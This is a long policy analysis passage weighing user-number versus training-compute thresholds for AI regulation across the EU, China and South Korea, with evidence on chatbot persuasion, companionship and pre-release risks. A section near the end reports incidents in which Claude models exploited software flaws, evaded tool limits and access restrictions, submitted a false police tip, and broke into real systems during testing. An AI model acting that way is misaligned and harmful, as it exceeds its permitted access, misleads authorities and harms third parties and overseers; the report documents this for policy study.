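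The Commission does have a common method for one purpose, which is setting the annual supervision fee that designated services pay, based partly on their user numbers. For the 2023 fees, it calculated those numbers with data from outside companies and described the method in an annex to each decision. Meta and TikTok sued. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), the General Court annulled the decisions because the method was an essential element of the fee, and the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act. The judges found no error in the obligation to pay, and they temporarily left the fees in place so that the Commission could correct the procedural mistake. A regulator that wanted to estimate the users of AI models from outside data would still have to expect the same kind of challenge.

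Counting business users has been no easier under the Digital Markets Act, which uses the same figure of 10,000 as the AI Act. Agence Europe's *General Court annuls designation of Meta as gatekeeper only as regards Marketplace* reports that the Court annulled Marketplace's designation under that law in June 2026. Meta had limited how many advertisements each user could publish, which removed the criterion for identifying business users. The Court held that the Commission was wrong to ignore this change and rely only on data from the three years before the designation. A company can therefore change its count of business users by changing its product's rules, even if the same people keep using the product.

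A platform can also lose its designation when its user count falls. The Commission designated the pornography site Stripchat in December 2023 and withdrew the designation in May 2025, and the extra duties ended four months later. Stripchat's owner still went to court to annul the original designation, arguing that new user data showed the site should never have been designated (Brandstätter, 2025, *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*). The General Court rejected the challenge in October 2026.

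Companies have a lot of money at stake in these cases. Verfassungsblog cites estimates for a single large platform that range from $150 million to €260 million a year. One comes from the research arm of an industry association and may be high, but even a tenth of these sums would pay for a lot of litigation. Amazon has appealed against its designation even though its 181.3 million reported users put it far above the threshold.

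### China: an assessment at launch and another at scale

China's measures on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, apply to products that imitate a person's character and way of talking and engage with users emotionally, such as companion chatbots. A provider must carry out a security assessment when it launches such a service and another when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

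Either figure is enough, and they catch different services. A companion app with 150,000 registered users who all talk to it every month passes the monthly figure. An older app with 1.2 million accounts, 20,000 of them still in use, passes the registration figure. Accounts accumulate unless people delete them, so a service can eventually reach a million without ever being very popular.

The monthly figure is 1/450 of the DSA's, although China has about three times as many people as the EU. This is partly because the measures cover a narrower class of product. Companion chatbots may also get much heavier use, so a hundred thousand people who each spend two hours with one every evening may add up to a lot of exposure.

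The assessment at launch addresses a gap in a pure user-count trigger, since a product can gain a large audience before anyone has counted its users. The later assessment can draw on evidence that did not exist at launch, such as how long people spend with the service and whether some become dependent on it. REACH similarly requires further studies from a company whose tonnage grows.

The Chinese trigger also needs no designation. The provider has to act when its own count passes the threshold, so there is no delay like the ten months the Commission took with ChatGPT. But the regulator depends on the provider to notice that it has passed the threshold and to count honestly. A company that counts 95,000 monthly users has a reason not to look for a more accurate method, because the new count might put it over the threshold.

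The measures could also lead to a dispute like the one over search engines. Many people use general assistants for companionship, although the developers sell them as tools for work. Whether such an assistant counts as a human-like service matters more than its user count, because any popular assistant would easily pass 100,000 monthly users. The measures have been in force for less than five months, so it is too early to know how officials will classify these assistants.

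### South Korea: users for one duty, compute for another

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, contains both kinds of trigger and uses them for different duties. A foreign AI company without an office in the country must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of three conditions:

- Its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million).
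- Its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won (roughly $7 million).
- It had at least 1 million users a day in South Korea, on average, over the last three months of the previous year.

The representative deals with the Korean government on the company's behalf, for instance by submitting the results of its safety measures. A company that fails to appoint one can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

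The safety duties have a separate trigger, which does not depend on how many Koreans use the system. They apply to AI systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP that also meet criteria for how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and be able to monitor and respond to accidents.

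Daily and monthly user counts can rank services differently. Suppose 3 million people each use a tax assistant once a month, while 1.2 million people use a companion app every day. The tax assistant has more monthly users but averages only about 100,000 a day, so only the companion app's developer needs a representative. A daily count gives more weight to frequent use, which makes it a somewhat better proxy for exposure.

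The trigger is also slow. If a foreign chatbot reaches 2 million daily users in February, its users are not counted until the last three months of the year, and its developer does not need a representative until the following year. A delay of about ten months probably does little damage when the duty is to appoint a contact person.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, objects that the user and revenue test measures the size of a company's business, which is a poor guide to the risks of its AI. A firm with a popular photo-editing app could need a representative, while a small firm that sells hiring software to Korean employers might not, even though its software's mistakes could keep people from getting jobs.

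Defenders of the test can reply that it does not have to measure risk, because it triggers a duty to appoint a representative whom the Korean authorities can contact, not a safety duty. A foreign service with more Korean users will generate more complaints and questions, whether it edits photographs or screens job applicants. The law uses a compute threshold and accompanying criteria to determine who must manage advanced AI risks.

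This answer works well for the user figure but less well for total revenue. A manufacturer with worldwide sales of 1 trillion won might have only a few hundred users of its AI service in South Korea. Its size would mean it could afford a representative, but would not make the authorities more likely to need to reach it. The triggers could also miss a well-funded foreign start-up that trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP before it had much revenue or many Korean users. The start-up might then owe the safety duties without having to appoint anyone in the country to answer for them.

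### Delay, scope and dispute

| Trigger | What it counts | Figure | Duty | Who establishes that it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Digital Services Act | Average monthly users of a platform or search engine in the EU | 45 million | Yearly risk assessment, risk reduction, audits, data access | The Commission, by designation |
| China, measures on human-like AI | Registered or monthly active users of a service | 1 million or 100,000 | A further security assessment, after the one at launch | The provider |
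| South Korea, local representative | Revenue, or average daily users in the country | 1 trillion won in total, 10 billion won from AI, or 1 million users | Appointing a representative | The company |
| South Korea, safety duties | Training compute, with further criteria | 10^26 FLOP | Managing risks and responding to accidents | The developer |

Counting users always takes some time, but in ChatGPT's case the longest delay came after the count was public. A law can remove most of that delay by making the company responsible for applying the trigger, but the law then relies on the company's honesty. Whether a delay is acceptable depends on the purpose of the duty. A few months matter less for a yearly audit than for a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

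The user counts apply to a search engine, a companion service or a company, not to a model, so a model whose users are spread over many moderately popular products can fall outside all of them. Counting users by service is easier, since the company that runs a service usually has the records. It also places the duty on whoever designs the product that people use, which makes sense for harms such as emotional dependence but less sense for dangerous abilities shared by every product built on the model.

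The European court cases are weak evidence that user numbers are too contestable for a legal threshold. Zalando's case arose from a site that mixed two businesses on the same pages, and the dispute over ChatGPT was about a definition. Most of the 28 designated services are so far above 45 million users that a 20% counting error would not affect their designation. Roblox, at 46.6 million, is one of the few exceptions. The apparent lack of disputes in China and South Korea is also weak evidence that their counts work better, because one law is less than five months old and the other is still in a period without fines.

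## The argument that duties should grow with reach

Laws in the EU, China and South Korea already use user numbers to decide who owes certain duties. A more ambitious proposal is that developers should do more safety work as more people use their models, much as chemical companies supply more data as their tonnage grows. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Some AI harms are small for each person but add up across many users.
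2. The number of users tracks the total harm.
3. Training compute does not track it.
4. The duties that a user threshold brings into force would reduce the harm.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. For example, a law could measure the right thing perfectly and still achieve nothing if it required the wrong work from companies.

### How slight effects could add up

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Röttger and colleagues start from the fact that chat assistants influence what information people come across and how they see it. The effect on one person's beliefs may be slight and gradual, but if millions of people use the same model, the effects all push in the same direction.

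Most of the resulting risks come from bias, in the sense of a model's tendency to select or frame information in a particular way. A politically biased model might argue against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it. A model with a gender bias might repeat stereotypes when it helps people write stories. One that favours American customs could gradually make societies more alike and serve people from other cultures less well. A model could also give users false ideas about climate change.

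Harms from reach don't require advanced capabilities, since any reasonably capable language model can be biased. Röttger and colleagues accept that these harms are probably less severe than the worst harms from the most capable models, and that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. But experts disagree about how likely the most capable models are to cause one, while harms from reach are "almost certainly materialising right now". Harms from reach also come from ordinary use, whereas dangerous capabilities matter most when someone misuses them.

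This argument rests on plausibility, because the study cites no measurements of how much a biased chatbot changes people's minds. Other researchers have since measured something similar.

### Measured effects on political opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, and then rated the statement again. The researchers told the model to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. They measured the effect as the difference in average final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

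The leading models of the time moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points. Conversation moved it 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, so a 10-point shift would have shrunk to about 4 points.

Opinions about candidates seem harder to change. In an experiment published in *Nature*, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale after about six minutes. AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* puts this at roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Scientific American quotes one of the researchers calling the shift "not a huge effect".

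Chatbots can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects in experiments with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom could sign a real petition with their name and email address. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which covers 16,088 conversations, reports that leading models changed political attitudes more than professional canvassers did.

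An earlier comparison had a different result. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds, using 5,267 participants, and found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive. The two studies tested different models, and the earlier one compared the chatbot with a professional video rather than a person typing. Even a chatbot that is only as persuasive as a campaign advertisement has some effect, and it may talk to its users every day.

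A bigger problem for the argument is that in nearly all these experiments the model was instructed to persuade, whereas Röttger and colleagues worry about a slant that nobody asked for, in conversations about something else. Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants in the *Nature* experiment knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it isn't clear that the effects would carry over to real politics.

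The nearest evidence on bias itself is an experiment by Fisher and colleagues, which *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) summarises. Models with a partisan bias shifted people's policy opinions and budget allocations towards the model's side, even when people supported the other party. Recognising the bias gave little protection. Explicit warnings may work better. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT was less persuasive after researchers told people it was biased against their party.

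Real political conversations with chatbots are also fairly mundane. According to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 89.5% of users' political messages involve looking something up, writing, or dealing with documents, so a nine-minute debate is a poor model of everyday use. Chatbots could still influence users, because a slanted selection of facts would matter when people look things up. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were most persuasive when told to pack their arguments with information.

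### A 0.1% effect on 100 million users

Suppose that ordinary use of a slanted chatbot changes how 0.1% of its users vote. If it has 100 million users, it changes 100,000 votes. A chatbot that changes the votes of 10% of its 10,000 users changes 1,000. The first chatbot changes a hundred times as many votes, despite having less influence on each user, because it has ten thousand times as many users.

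The figure of 0.1% is an assumption, and it would be very hard to check. If opinion is split about evenly, the standard formula for the size of an experiment gives:

people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.001² ≈ 3.9 million

Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the usual allowances for false alarms and missed effects, 0.25 is the variance of an evenly split vote, and 0.001 is the effect. The two groups together would need nearly 8 million people, about a hundred times as many as Hackenburg and colleagues recruited. So an effect could be large enough to decide a close election and still be too small for any academic experiment to detect. However, the true effect might be a tenth of that size, or zero.

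A company with 100 million users could run an experiment of that size by giving half of them a differently trained version of its model. It would then have to ask millions of people how they voted, and few of them would want to be asked.

The total also depends on whether the effects point the same way. If two chatbots with 50 million users each have equal and opposite slants, each changes 50,000 votes, but the changes cancel out and the election result stays the same. Full cancellation seems unlikely at present, since *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) notes that most larger language models lean slightly to the left on average. Some biases, such as stereotypes about women, are not offset because nobody sells a chatbot with the opposite bias.

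### Companionship and loneliness

Some possible harms from wide use are larger for each person. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend were lonelier. The survey cannot show whether lonely people turn to AI, AI makes people lonelier, or something else causes both. Having no trusted adult outside the family, for instance, was strongly associated with having none of the kinds of friendship covered in the survey.

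*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months, which helps to establish whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. According to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), the research gives "a pretty clear no" on whether talking to a chatbot makes people less lonely. According to the article's headline, it even makes them lonelier. A year of data can't settle that, because people chose how much to use a chatbot, and whatever led them to use it more might also have made them lonelier.

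The evidence for harms that add up across many users is therefore uneven. Chatbots can clearly change political opinions when instructed to. Unintended bias plausibly changes them too, but by an unknown amount. The link between AI companions and loneliness is real but unexplained.

### When one model fails for everyone

Wide use also creates the risk that people who depend on the same model will all lose access to it, or all get the same wrong answer, at once. The harm to each person may be large.

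Suppose 10 million people use AI at work, and every model has a 1% chance of a serious fault in any month. If the users are spread evenly over 100 models that fail independently, an average of one model fails each month, affecting 100,000 people. If everyone uses the same model, it fails in one month out of 100 on average, affecting all 10 million. The expected number of people affected is 100,000 a month in both cases.

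The single large failure is probably worse. When an assistant breaks down, people turn to a colleague or a rival product, but ten million people can't all do that on the same morning. Shared errors are also harder to notice. If a doctor and a pharmacist check a dose with different models, a mistake by one model will probably show up as a disagreement, whereas if they use the same model, the pharmacist's check may just repeat the mistake.

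*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* raises a similar concern about opinions, which it calls "manufactured consensus". It cites a finding that flattering chatbots endorse users' beliefs almost 50% more than other people judging the same situation do, and that users trust such chatbots more. It suggests showing users more varied chatbot personas, but notes that researchers have hardly studied whether this would help.

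The number of users limits how many people one fault can affect directly, but it is a poor measure of how much those people depend on the model. Ten million people who could easily switch to another app are less exposed than a hundred hospitals with no alternative. Spreading users over several models also reduces the risk less if the models were trained on the same data or on each other's outputs. One advantage of concentrating users on a single model is that the developer can correct a fault for everyone at once.

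### Hours, age and purpose

A user count would track the total harm well if people used AI in similar ways. For harms that grow with use, the total is roughly:

total harm = users × hours per user × harm per hour

Only the number of users appears in the count. Here are two invented services:

| | General assistant | Companion app for teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 12 million | 200,000 |
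| Use per person | 10 minutes a month | 1 hour a day |
| Total hours a month | 2 million | 6 million |

The companion app has a sixtieth of the assistant's users but three times its total hours of use. If an hour of use does five times as much harm to a lonely 15-year-old as to an adult translating an email, the app does 15 times as much harm in total as the assistant. But a threshold of 1 million users would cover only the assistant.

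Time per user can vary about as much as user numbers do. Someone who asks a chatbot for an occasional recipe might use it for five minutes a month, while someone who talks to a companion for two hours every evening uses it for 3,600 minutes. The second person's use is 720 times the first's, which is about the ratio of ChatGPT search's 185.6 million EU users to those of a service with 260,000.

Surveys show some of this variation. In the Gallup data that Gault describes, almost 40% of young people in Brazil used AI daily, compared with about 20% in the United States, Canada and the UK. Age matters as well, but the risk doesn't stop at 18. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with language models. (This isn't directly comparable with Gallup's 33%, since the two surveys defined such use differently.)

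What people use chatbots for may matter most. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that most children use them for homework and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious, and that the way they use them is linked to their mental health. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) describes a Stanford study of over 1,000 users of Character.AI, a service for designing and talking to artificial characters. In the study, adults with few social ties who used the service to make virtual friends had poor wellbeing.

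Models also differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared models from four companies, and the models' ranking by persuasiveness was consistent across policy issues. Two models with the same number of users can therefore have different effects on public opinion.

Röttger and colleagues leave all this out of their measure because they assume that a regulator cannot know anything about the content of people's conversations. But a regulator could know that a product is a companion app, or ask its maker how many hours people spend on it, without reading any conversations. Tonnage has the same weakness. The ratio of intake to production differed by a factor of 300,000 between two chemicals, and knowing what a chemical was used for was the best remedy there too. User numbers are a decent guide to whether the harm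 from one service is growing, but they are much less reliable for comparing a companion app with a translation tool.

### What compute predicts about these harms

Training compute doesn't show how many people use a model, but it might predict how strongly the model affects each of them. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this with models whose compute differed by more than a factor of 10,000. Each tenfold increase was associated with about 1.6 points more persuasion, so compute has some relevance.

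What developers did after pre-training could matter more than compute. Two versions of GPT-4o with the same estimated compute differed by 3.5 points. On the fitted line, a gain of that size would take about 160 times as much compute (3.5 ÷ 1.59 ≈ 2.2, and 10^2.2 ≈ 160).

The researchers also improved a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, by generating at least 12 possible replies at each turn and having another model pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. By the Epoch AI estimates the researchers used, GPT-4o took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The small model took about 7.5 × 10^23, which is about a fiftieth as much and far below the EU threshold of 10^25.

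This evidence against compute as a proxy for persuasion is weaker than it looks, because the model that picked the replies was itself a version of GPT-4o. The experiment shows that a small model can be very persuasive with a large model's help at every turn, which is less alarming than a small model that can do it alone.

Companies that run the most popular chatbots have usually spent heavily on training, so the compute threshold probably covers many of the most widely used models already. A user threshold would mainly add older and smaller models inside popular products. Developers of the other widely used models already owe the AI Act's extra duties, so the question for those models is whether the duties address bias, misinformation or loneliness.

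### What the Code of Practice requires

The AI Act's Code of Practice describes how developers can meet their duties. The Code is voluntary, but WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) warns that developers who don't follow it may face closer scrutiny, since they must show compliance in some other way.

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained 16 commitments just for models with systemic risk. Röttger and colleagues found that the draft centred on capabilities. The four risks it singled out all came from advanced abilities, while it listed discrimination and threats to democracy among other risks that developers might consider. Some commitments, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, had little to do with bias. Others were general enough to help. For example, a developer's report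 on its model could include tests for bias as well as tests for dangerous abilities. Röttger and colleagues concluded that the commitments "seem compatible" with risks from reach.

That conclusion is modest, because a duty can be compatible with reducing a harm without requiring anyone to reduce it. It also concerns a superseded text, since the final Code came out three months before the Joint Research Centre published the study in October 2025.

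The final version, in the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter*, has the same emphasis. It lists three "essential" characteristics of a systemic risk, one of which is that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. That a risk increases with reach is only a "contributing" characteristic. This matches Hacker and colleagues' reading of the Act. Bias that is no worse in the most advanced models would therefore not qualify as a systemic risk.

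Developers must always assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Only manipulation resembles the harms that Röttger and colleagues describe. The Code defines it as the "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. That definition fits the persuasion experiments, in which someone told a model to change people's minds, but probably not a slant that nobody intended.

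Reach does appear elsewhere in the Code. Developers must consider possible sources of risk, including discriminatory bias and the number of people who use a model, whether directly or through other products. When listing possible risks, they must also draw on examples such as harm to public mental health, non-discrimination and democratic processes. They may schedule their lighter tests according to how many people have access to the model. A company that took reach seriously could do a lot under these provisions, but one that didn't could probably consider its model's bias, decide that the bias isn't specific to advanced capabilities, and do nothing more about it.

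A popular but less capable model might also qualify for one of the Code's main exemptions. Developers normally need independent outside evaluators, but they can do without them for a given risk if the model scores no higher on the relevant tests than a model already accepted as safe and the developer knows of no other difference that would make it more dangerous. Models designated for their reach rather than their abilities are the most likely to meet these conditions.

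The experts who led the drafting seem to have wanted this focus. In a statement published with the final text, they said they had assumed the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. One option they gave the Commission was to state clearly that the duties cover only risks specific to the most advanced models.

So the premise that the duties would reduce the harm is the weakest of the four, at least for the AI Act as it stands. Different duties might do better. Developers can control persuasiveness because it depends so much on post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so a duty to measure accuracy in political conversations and publish the results would at least address a known problem. The Digital Services Act's risk assessments cover elections and mental health, but it is unknown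 whether they will change how ChatGPT behaves, since ChatGPT's extra duties under that Act have not yet begun.

### Success, politics and overlapping laws

One objection is that such duties penalize success. A company would have more obligations because people like its product, and a popular product presumably does more good as well as more harm.

The best argument for giving popular models more duties is that testing a model costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million, while the benefit of fixing a fault grows with every user. Suppose a test costs €2 million and lets the developer remove a fault that costs each user 10 cents. With 1 million users, the test prevents €100,000 of harm and isn't worth doing. With 100 million users, it prevents €10 million of harm, and it breaks even at 20 million users. This justifies requiring more testing of popular models without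 treating popularity as a fault, but only when the tests lead to a fix.

The objection has force near a threshold. A company just below the user limit has a reason to stop growing or to split its product. A small firm with a sudden hit might also struggle to pay for compliance. The Code recognises in principle that small and medium-sized companies should have simpler ways to comply, but having only ten employees is a weak reason for leniency if a firm has 20 million teenage users.

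Political control of content is a more serious worry. To measure bias, someone has to decide what an unbiased answer would be. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that emphasizing bias could make the law more contentious where people see bias as political rather than technical. In their example, a chatbot tends to argue against AI regulation. The officials judging whether it is biased would be the ones who enforce AI regulation.

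A law could reduce this danger by requiring companies to test their models and publish the results without telling them which answers the models should give. One test might ask a model mirror-image questions about two parties and compare the replies. Another might check facts, which seems safer than judging opinions, but the results can still favor one party. In a commentary on the *Nature* experiment, quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that persuasive models can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when instructed to be truthful. If one party's chatbot makes more false claims than the other's, publishing the count will make the regulator look partisan to that party's supporters.

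The remaining objections are that such duties would duplicate existing law and take up the regulator's time. Consumer, product-safety and discrimination laws already cover some harms from chatbots, and the AI Act has separate rules for uses such as hiring and lending. Those laws work best when an identifiable person can show a specific loss. They are much better suited to the case of a child badly hurt by a companion app than to that of 100 million people with slightly distorted views, none of whom could prove anything in court. The overlap with the Digital Services Act is considerable for a service like ChatGPT, but smaller for a model whose users are spread across many small apps.

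Röttger and colleagues also point out that a regulator would need experts on social harms as well as security, and that a wider scope could draw attention away from advanced capabilities. The Code's drafters thought the Commission's AI safety unit needed 100 staff even if only 5 to 15 companies had systemic-risk duties. If checking popular models for bias took staff away from checking the most capable ones, the law would reduce harms that are almost certainly happening but increase the risk of rarer and much worse ones.

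## Dangers that arise before a model has users

The case against using user numbers to trigger safety duties starts from those rarer and worse harms. It has four steps:

1. The gravest harms depend on what a model can do, and hardly at all on how many people use it.
2. Some of these harms can occur before the developer releases the model.
3. Protective duties, such as securing the weights and testing for dangerous abilities, must therefore apply before there are any users to count.
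4. A developer knows its training compute early enough for those duties.

Transformer's 2024 essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes most of this argument. It focuses on "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that models lacked at the time but might soon acquire, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon. The essay proposes testing the models trained with the most compute for these abilities and restricting a model only if the tests find them. It rejects user numbers because they track a model's performance even less well than compute does, and because nobody can measure them until after release. It accepts that compute thresholds do little about racial bias, so it leaves room for other rules on harms that add up across many users.

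### What has happened since 2024

Later events support the complaint about timing, since ChatGPT's extra duties under the Digital Services Act will begin nearly 21 months after it passed the user threshold.

The essay gives no data for its claim about performance, but recent tests illustrate it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures whether models can break into simulated company networks without human help. In April 2026 it reported the first success against a small, weakly defended network. By December, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into its hardest network in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model failed every time. If OpenAI moved its customers from the earlier model to one of the newer ones, the number of users would stay about the same while the hazard rose sharply.

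Compute might not have separated these models either. All three presumably took far more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so the EU threshold would cover the one that failed along with the two that succeeded. It took a test to tell them apart. The essay recommends this approach, with a compute threshold to determine which models are covered and tests to distinguish among them.

AISI switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so its results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. This makes the results relevant to the risk that a thief steals the weights and removes the safeguards. AISI acknowledges that its simulated networks lack active defenders, so a real company might be harder to attack.

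These results also undermine part of the essay's plan. It suggested setting a threshold between GPT-4's compute and that expected for GPT-5, then raising it if tests at the new level found nothing dangerous. Tests have now found a dangerous ability in cyberattacks, so raising the threshold further would exempt models that may have the same ability. Better training methods will presumably bring that ability to smaller models too. The essay set this problem aside in a closing note because it dealt only with the first appearance of a dangerous ability.

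Its answer to cheating is also less convincing now. It argued that hardly any company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That is plausible for the largest models, but a training run of 10^25 FLOP may now cost only a few million dollars, which many more companies can afford.

### Why a one-tonne floor suits chemicals better than models

The harm that most chemicals do increases with their quantity. Suppose 10 grams of a solvent are enough to injure someone. A company that makes 900 kilograms a year, just under REACH's one-tonne threshold, could injure at most 90,000 people with a year's output. The actual number would be lower, because most of the solvent will evaporate or end up as waste. To injure many more people, the company would have to make more solvent, which would take it over the threshold.

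The floor works less well for very toxic substances. If one milligram is enough to injure someone, 900 kilograms contain 900 million harmful doses. But the mass of a substance still limits how many people it can injure, and a regulator who knows the harmful dose can calculate that limit.

A model's weights are stored as a file that can be copied. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can copy in about 27 minutes. The copy can do everything the original can. One person with enough chips could use a hundred copies to attack a hundred company networks. The cost of chips limits an attacker, but a count of the model's users does not measure how many chips an attacker has.

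Still, the first premise is too strong if it means that user numbers are irrelevant to grave harms. More users means a greater chance that one of them is malicious. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a model for a serious attack. If users are a random sample of people, the chance that *n* users include at least one attacker is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^*n*:

| Users | Chance of at least one attacker |
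|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10% |
| 100,000 | about 63% |
| 1 million | over 99.99% |

On these made-up numbers, a threshold of several million users would take effect long after an attacker was almost certain to have access. More users would still mean more attackers and so more risk, but a single attacker may be enough to cause a disaster. Attackers also aren't a random sample. A criminal who wants to break into a bank will look for the most capable model available, even if few other people have heard of it.

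### Real effects outside the market

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, gives examples of a model affecting the outside world when no customer is using it. It describes four kinds of behaviour by the company's Claude models:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
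- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token;
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

The second kind includes a false tip to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to think up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Anthropic's instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained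 no description. The tip, dated 18 July, went to spam, and the police did not pass it on for investigation. Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, so the incident shows that a model can do harm outside the market but not that it can do so before release. Incidents in cybersecurity tests are better evidence for the second premise. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-deployment tests. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* adds a case from January 2026, in which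 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system.

None of this amounts to a catastrophe. Anthropic notes in its assessment of the cybersecurity incidents that the models kept to the exercises they were given and never tried to hide what they did. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. But Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real.

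So models have already had real effects before release, but grave harm at that stage is still a prediction. It rests mainly on the possibility that someone steals the weights or that a very capable model acts against its developer's wishes inside the company, either of which could happen before the model has any customers.

The incidents also complicate the third premise, because they happened during testing, which is one of the duties the premise would bring forward. A law that required earlier testing without requiring developers to isolate the tests could cause more break-ins. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

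### The dispute over internal deployment in the AI Act

Developers often use a model themselves before they sell it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Pistillo also cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Companies can use internal models to help design and train new ones. A model that is never released has no outside users to count, however capable it becomes.

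It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these models, largely because the Act treats models and systems differently. A system combines one or more models with other components, such as the interface and tools through which people use it. Under Article 2, the Act applies to a system once its provider puts it "into service", which includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union". The Act could therefore cover a coding assistant that a developer gives only to its engineers in Dublin. For general-purpose models, however, Article 2 mentions only placing them on the market. On a plain reading, a model that nobody outside the company can use has not been placed on the market.

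Pistillo finds a way around this in recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Engineers rarely work with bare weights, so almost any serious internal use would involve a system. Pistillo considers this more persuasive than stretching "placing on the market" to include use in the provider's own business. The Commission's guidelines give some support to the stretched reading, since they list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. But that reading would leave little difference between the Act's two phrases.

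The same recital also helps the other side. The text, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, makes three statements in a row:

- The duties do not apply to a provider's own model if it uses the model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.
- Models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties.
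- The definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market.

A regulator could argue that "always" overrides the exemption for internal processes, so the most capable models are covered wherever they run. A developer could answer that its unreleased research model is not a general-purpose model under the third statement, so "always" does not apply to it. This answer has some weight because Article 3(63), which is binding, unlike a recital, contains the same exclusion.

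Article 2 itself contains two further exclusions. One covers research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo reads this exclusion as ending when staff start using a system, even if the public never does. The other covers models and systems that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. On Pistillo's reading, a model that runs experiments and also improves the company's products would not qualify.

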